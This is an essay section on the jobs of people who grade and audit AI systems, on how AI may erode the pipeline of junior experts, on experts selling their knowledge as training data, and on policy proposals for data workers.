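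Nobody has a good count of the people who grade, evaluate or audit AI systems, partly because the official US list of occupations has no separate category for them. A rough estimate can start from the size of the tasks. For each developer, about 120 people could recheck its AI judges every month across 50 kinds of work, and six auditors could work inside the company. Ten developers would then need 1,260 people. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, the total would be 12,600, or less than 0.01% of the US labour force.

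This leaves out people who check AI's work as part of another job, such as lawyers who review its memos at their own firm. These people probably outnumber everyone who grades or audits for developers. But they are mostly keeping part of an existing job, so they don't offset the jobs that disappear.

### Will there be enough experts?

Even a small workforce needs a supply of people who know their field, and Catalini and colleagues describe two ways that supply could shrink. In the "Missing Junior Loop", software takes over the routine work that used to turn beginners into experts. In the "Codifier's Curse", experts record what they know while checking AI, and those records are used to train their replacements.

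#### Fewer beginners become experts

Catalini and colleagues treat experience as a stock that fades unless people renew it:

rate of change of S_nm = δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1−γ) − d × S_nm

S_nm is people's accumulated experience. T_e is time spent in formal education, T_m is time on routine work, and T_sim is time practising in a simulation. The fidelity, σ, measures from 0 to 1 how useful an hour of simulation is compared with an hour of real work. A higher γ means theory matters more than practice. The constant δ is how fast people learn, and d is how fast experience is lost, for example when experts retire.

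Suppose γ is 0.3 and juniors' routine work falls from 20 hours a week to two. Experience eventually falls to 0.1^0.7, or 20%, of its old level. If the juniors spend the other 18 hours in simulations that are half as useful as real work, experience falls only to 66%.

The decline would be slow. If 5% of experience is lost each year and nobody uses simulations, 82% of the original stock is left after five years and about half after 20. A company could therefore stop training juniors today and still have plenty of experts for years. Once it noticed a shortage, training replacements would take many more years.

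But the equation leaves out what juniors might learn from checking AI's work, which could matter a great deal. A junior lawyer who compared hundreds of the models' memos with the contracts would surely learn something, especially if a partner explained what the junior had missed. Checking may still teach less than drafting, and pilots who rely on automation lose some of the skills they need when it fails. A law firm could test this by training one group of juniors on drafting and another on checking, then planting errors in new memos and counting how many each group caught.

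Erik Brynjolfsson and others found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. Catalini and colleagues cite this finding, which fits their theory, but it doesn't show that fewer people will become experts, because beginners may learn in other ways. Employers in general also hired unusually few people in 2025, which makes AI's effect harder to isolate.

#### What young mathematicians expect

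Mathematics may offer an early warning about job security. In October 2026, MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published "Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math", an anonymous survey with 268 responses from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

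DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) also reports that more than three-quarters of respondents said the speed of AI's progress was making them less motivated to do research. Of those who used AI in their research, more than half disliked using it. About 17% of all respondents were paying $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, often because they feared falling behind. Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results on October 6, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they may be more pessimistic now.

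However, the survey began as a questionnaire within one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also asked whether the chance of staying had fallen, which is a poor guide to how many people will leave. If every respondent's chance of staying fell from 80% to 75%, all of them would report a fall, but the share expected to leave would rise only from 20% to 25%.

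Other pressures can have a similar effect. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists soon after major changes to US science funding began in 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. Some young mathematicians may be reacting to the same cuts. To separate the causes, researchers could ask mathematicians in countries with stable funding the same questions, then check a few years later who left.

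Mathematicians who leave academia keep their knowledge, and one who moves to an AI company may spend more time checking proofs than a professor does. The bigger risk is that fewer people start a doctorate, which a survey of people already doing research can't measure.

#### Experts sell what they know

The Codifier's Curse works faster. When a lawyer corrects a model's memo, the correction fixes the memo and can also become training data. In Catalini and colleagues' equation, knowledge captured this way grows at a rate of β × T_nm, where T_nm is the time experts spend on steering and checking, and β is how much of their work the system records. Saving every correction and the reason for it raises β, which improves the model and reduces the need for the lawyer.

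Refusing to take part doesn't help an expert much if others with the same knowledge accept. Suppose 100 lawyers know the same thing, a developer will pay $20,000 to each one who explains it, and every lawyer will lose $60,000 in future earnings once the model has learned it. If all 100 refuse, nobody loses anything. But if even one accepts, the model learns it, and each lawyer who refused loses $60,000, while each who accepted loses $40,000 after the payment. Each lawyer is better off accepting unless they trust all the others to refuse.

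Some workers' knowledge has already lost its value. A linguist told Dzieza that in late 2025 it became harder to find questions the models got wrong. The linguist went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to one at best. The project ended, and five months later there was still no new work. In the union's survey, 52% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own.

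People's knowledge of their work may be harder to copy than this suggests. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) quotes Mary L. Gray, co-author of *Ghost Work*, who points out that technology researchers have no training in the study of social dynamics. Experts also keep learning. A lawyer who explains how courts read a clause today will know something new after the next ruling, although the model may need only one lawyer to explain the change.

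Experts' pay should rise if they are becoming scarce and fall if models are absorbing what they know. Average rates can't show which is happening, because developers keep moving to more expensive kinds of expert. Tracking what companies pay for the same task over several years would be more useful. The workers' accounts of shrinking rates suggest that models are absorbing knowledge faster than experts are becoming scarce, but suppliers may also be cutting rates because so many people want the work.

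The Missing Junior Loop also matters less if models learn to do the checking. A shortage of experts would be dangerous only if people still needed them. The worst case is that models learn enough to ruin the career but still can't replace the experts in it.

### What governments and companies could change

| Proposal | What it would change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people as employees if a company controls their work | They would get a minimum wage, overtime pay and the right to organise | Companies may hire fewer people or move work abroad |
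| Pay for waiting, tests and training | Advertised rates would be closer to real earnings | Companies may lower the rate to compensate |
| Require notice, or pay when a project stops early | Suppliers and developers would bear more of the risk | Small projects would become more expensive |
| Limit confidentiality terms | Workers could compare pay and prove their experience | Clients would need another way to protect real secrets |
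| Let experts sell their knowledge collectively | They couldn't undercut each other | Experts outside the group could still sell |
| Pay for simulated practice | Beginners could gain experience without routine jobs | Practice may not carry over to real work |

The Communications Workers of America wants companies to let data workers organise and bargain without fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement. This would do developers little harm, since workers can discuss pay and deadlines without revealing what the model got wrong.

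Europe has gone furthest in regulating employment status. Member states had to write the EU's Platform Work Directive into national law by December 2, 2026. It requires them to presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also restricts how platforms monitor people and requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. It covers online work done in the EU, even when the platform is based elsewhere, but not work done in countries such as Kenya or the Philippines.

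Requiring notice before a project ends would most directly address the most common complaint in the workers' accounts. If the 5,000 people on Mercor's Meta project worked 30 hours a week, two weeks' pay at $21 an hour would have cost $6.3 million. A rule could let the supplier pass this cost on to the developer, which decides when the project ends and can most easily plan for it.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Dzieza that people who produce data may need union-like organisations that own the data collectively, so that companies can't play them off against each other. The 100 lawyers in the example could together demand at least $60,000 each, or a payment every time a customer uses the model. Such a group would work only if nearly everyone with the knowledge joined, so it suits a small licensed profession better than general writing. Governments would also have to exempt these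 groups from the competition rules that stop independent businesses from fixing prices.

None of this would train new experts. Catalini and colleagues want governments to widen access to simulated practice, where a beginner could work through hundreds of invented contracts and get immediate corrections. Models already generate such contracts to train other models, so the material should be cheap. Learners would still need an income, because they would pay to practise instead of earning as they learn. A government could cover these costs in the few fields where it expects to need human checkers for decades. A law firm could also pay a few juniors to practise by letting them draft some memos before they see the model's version.
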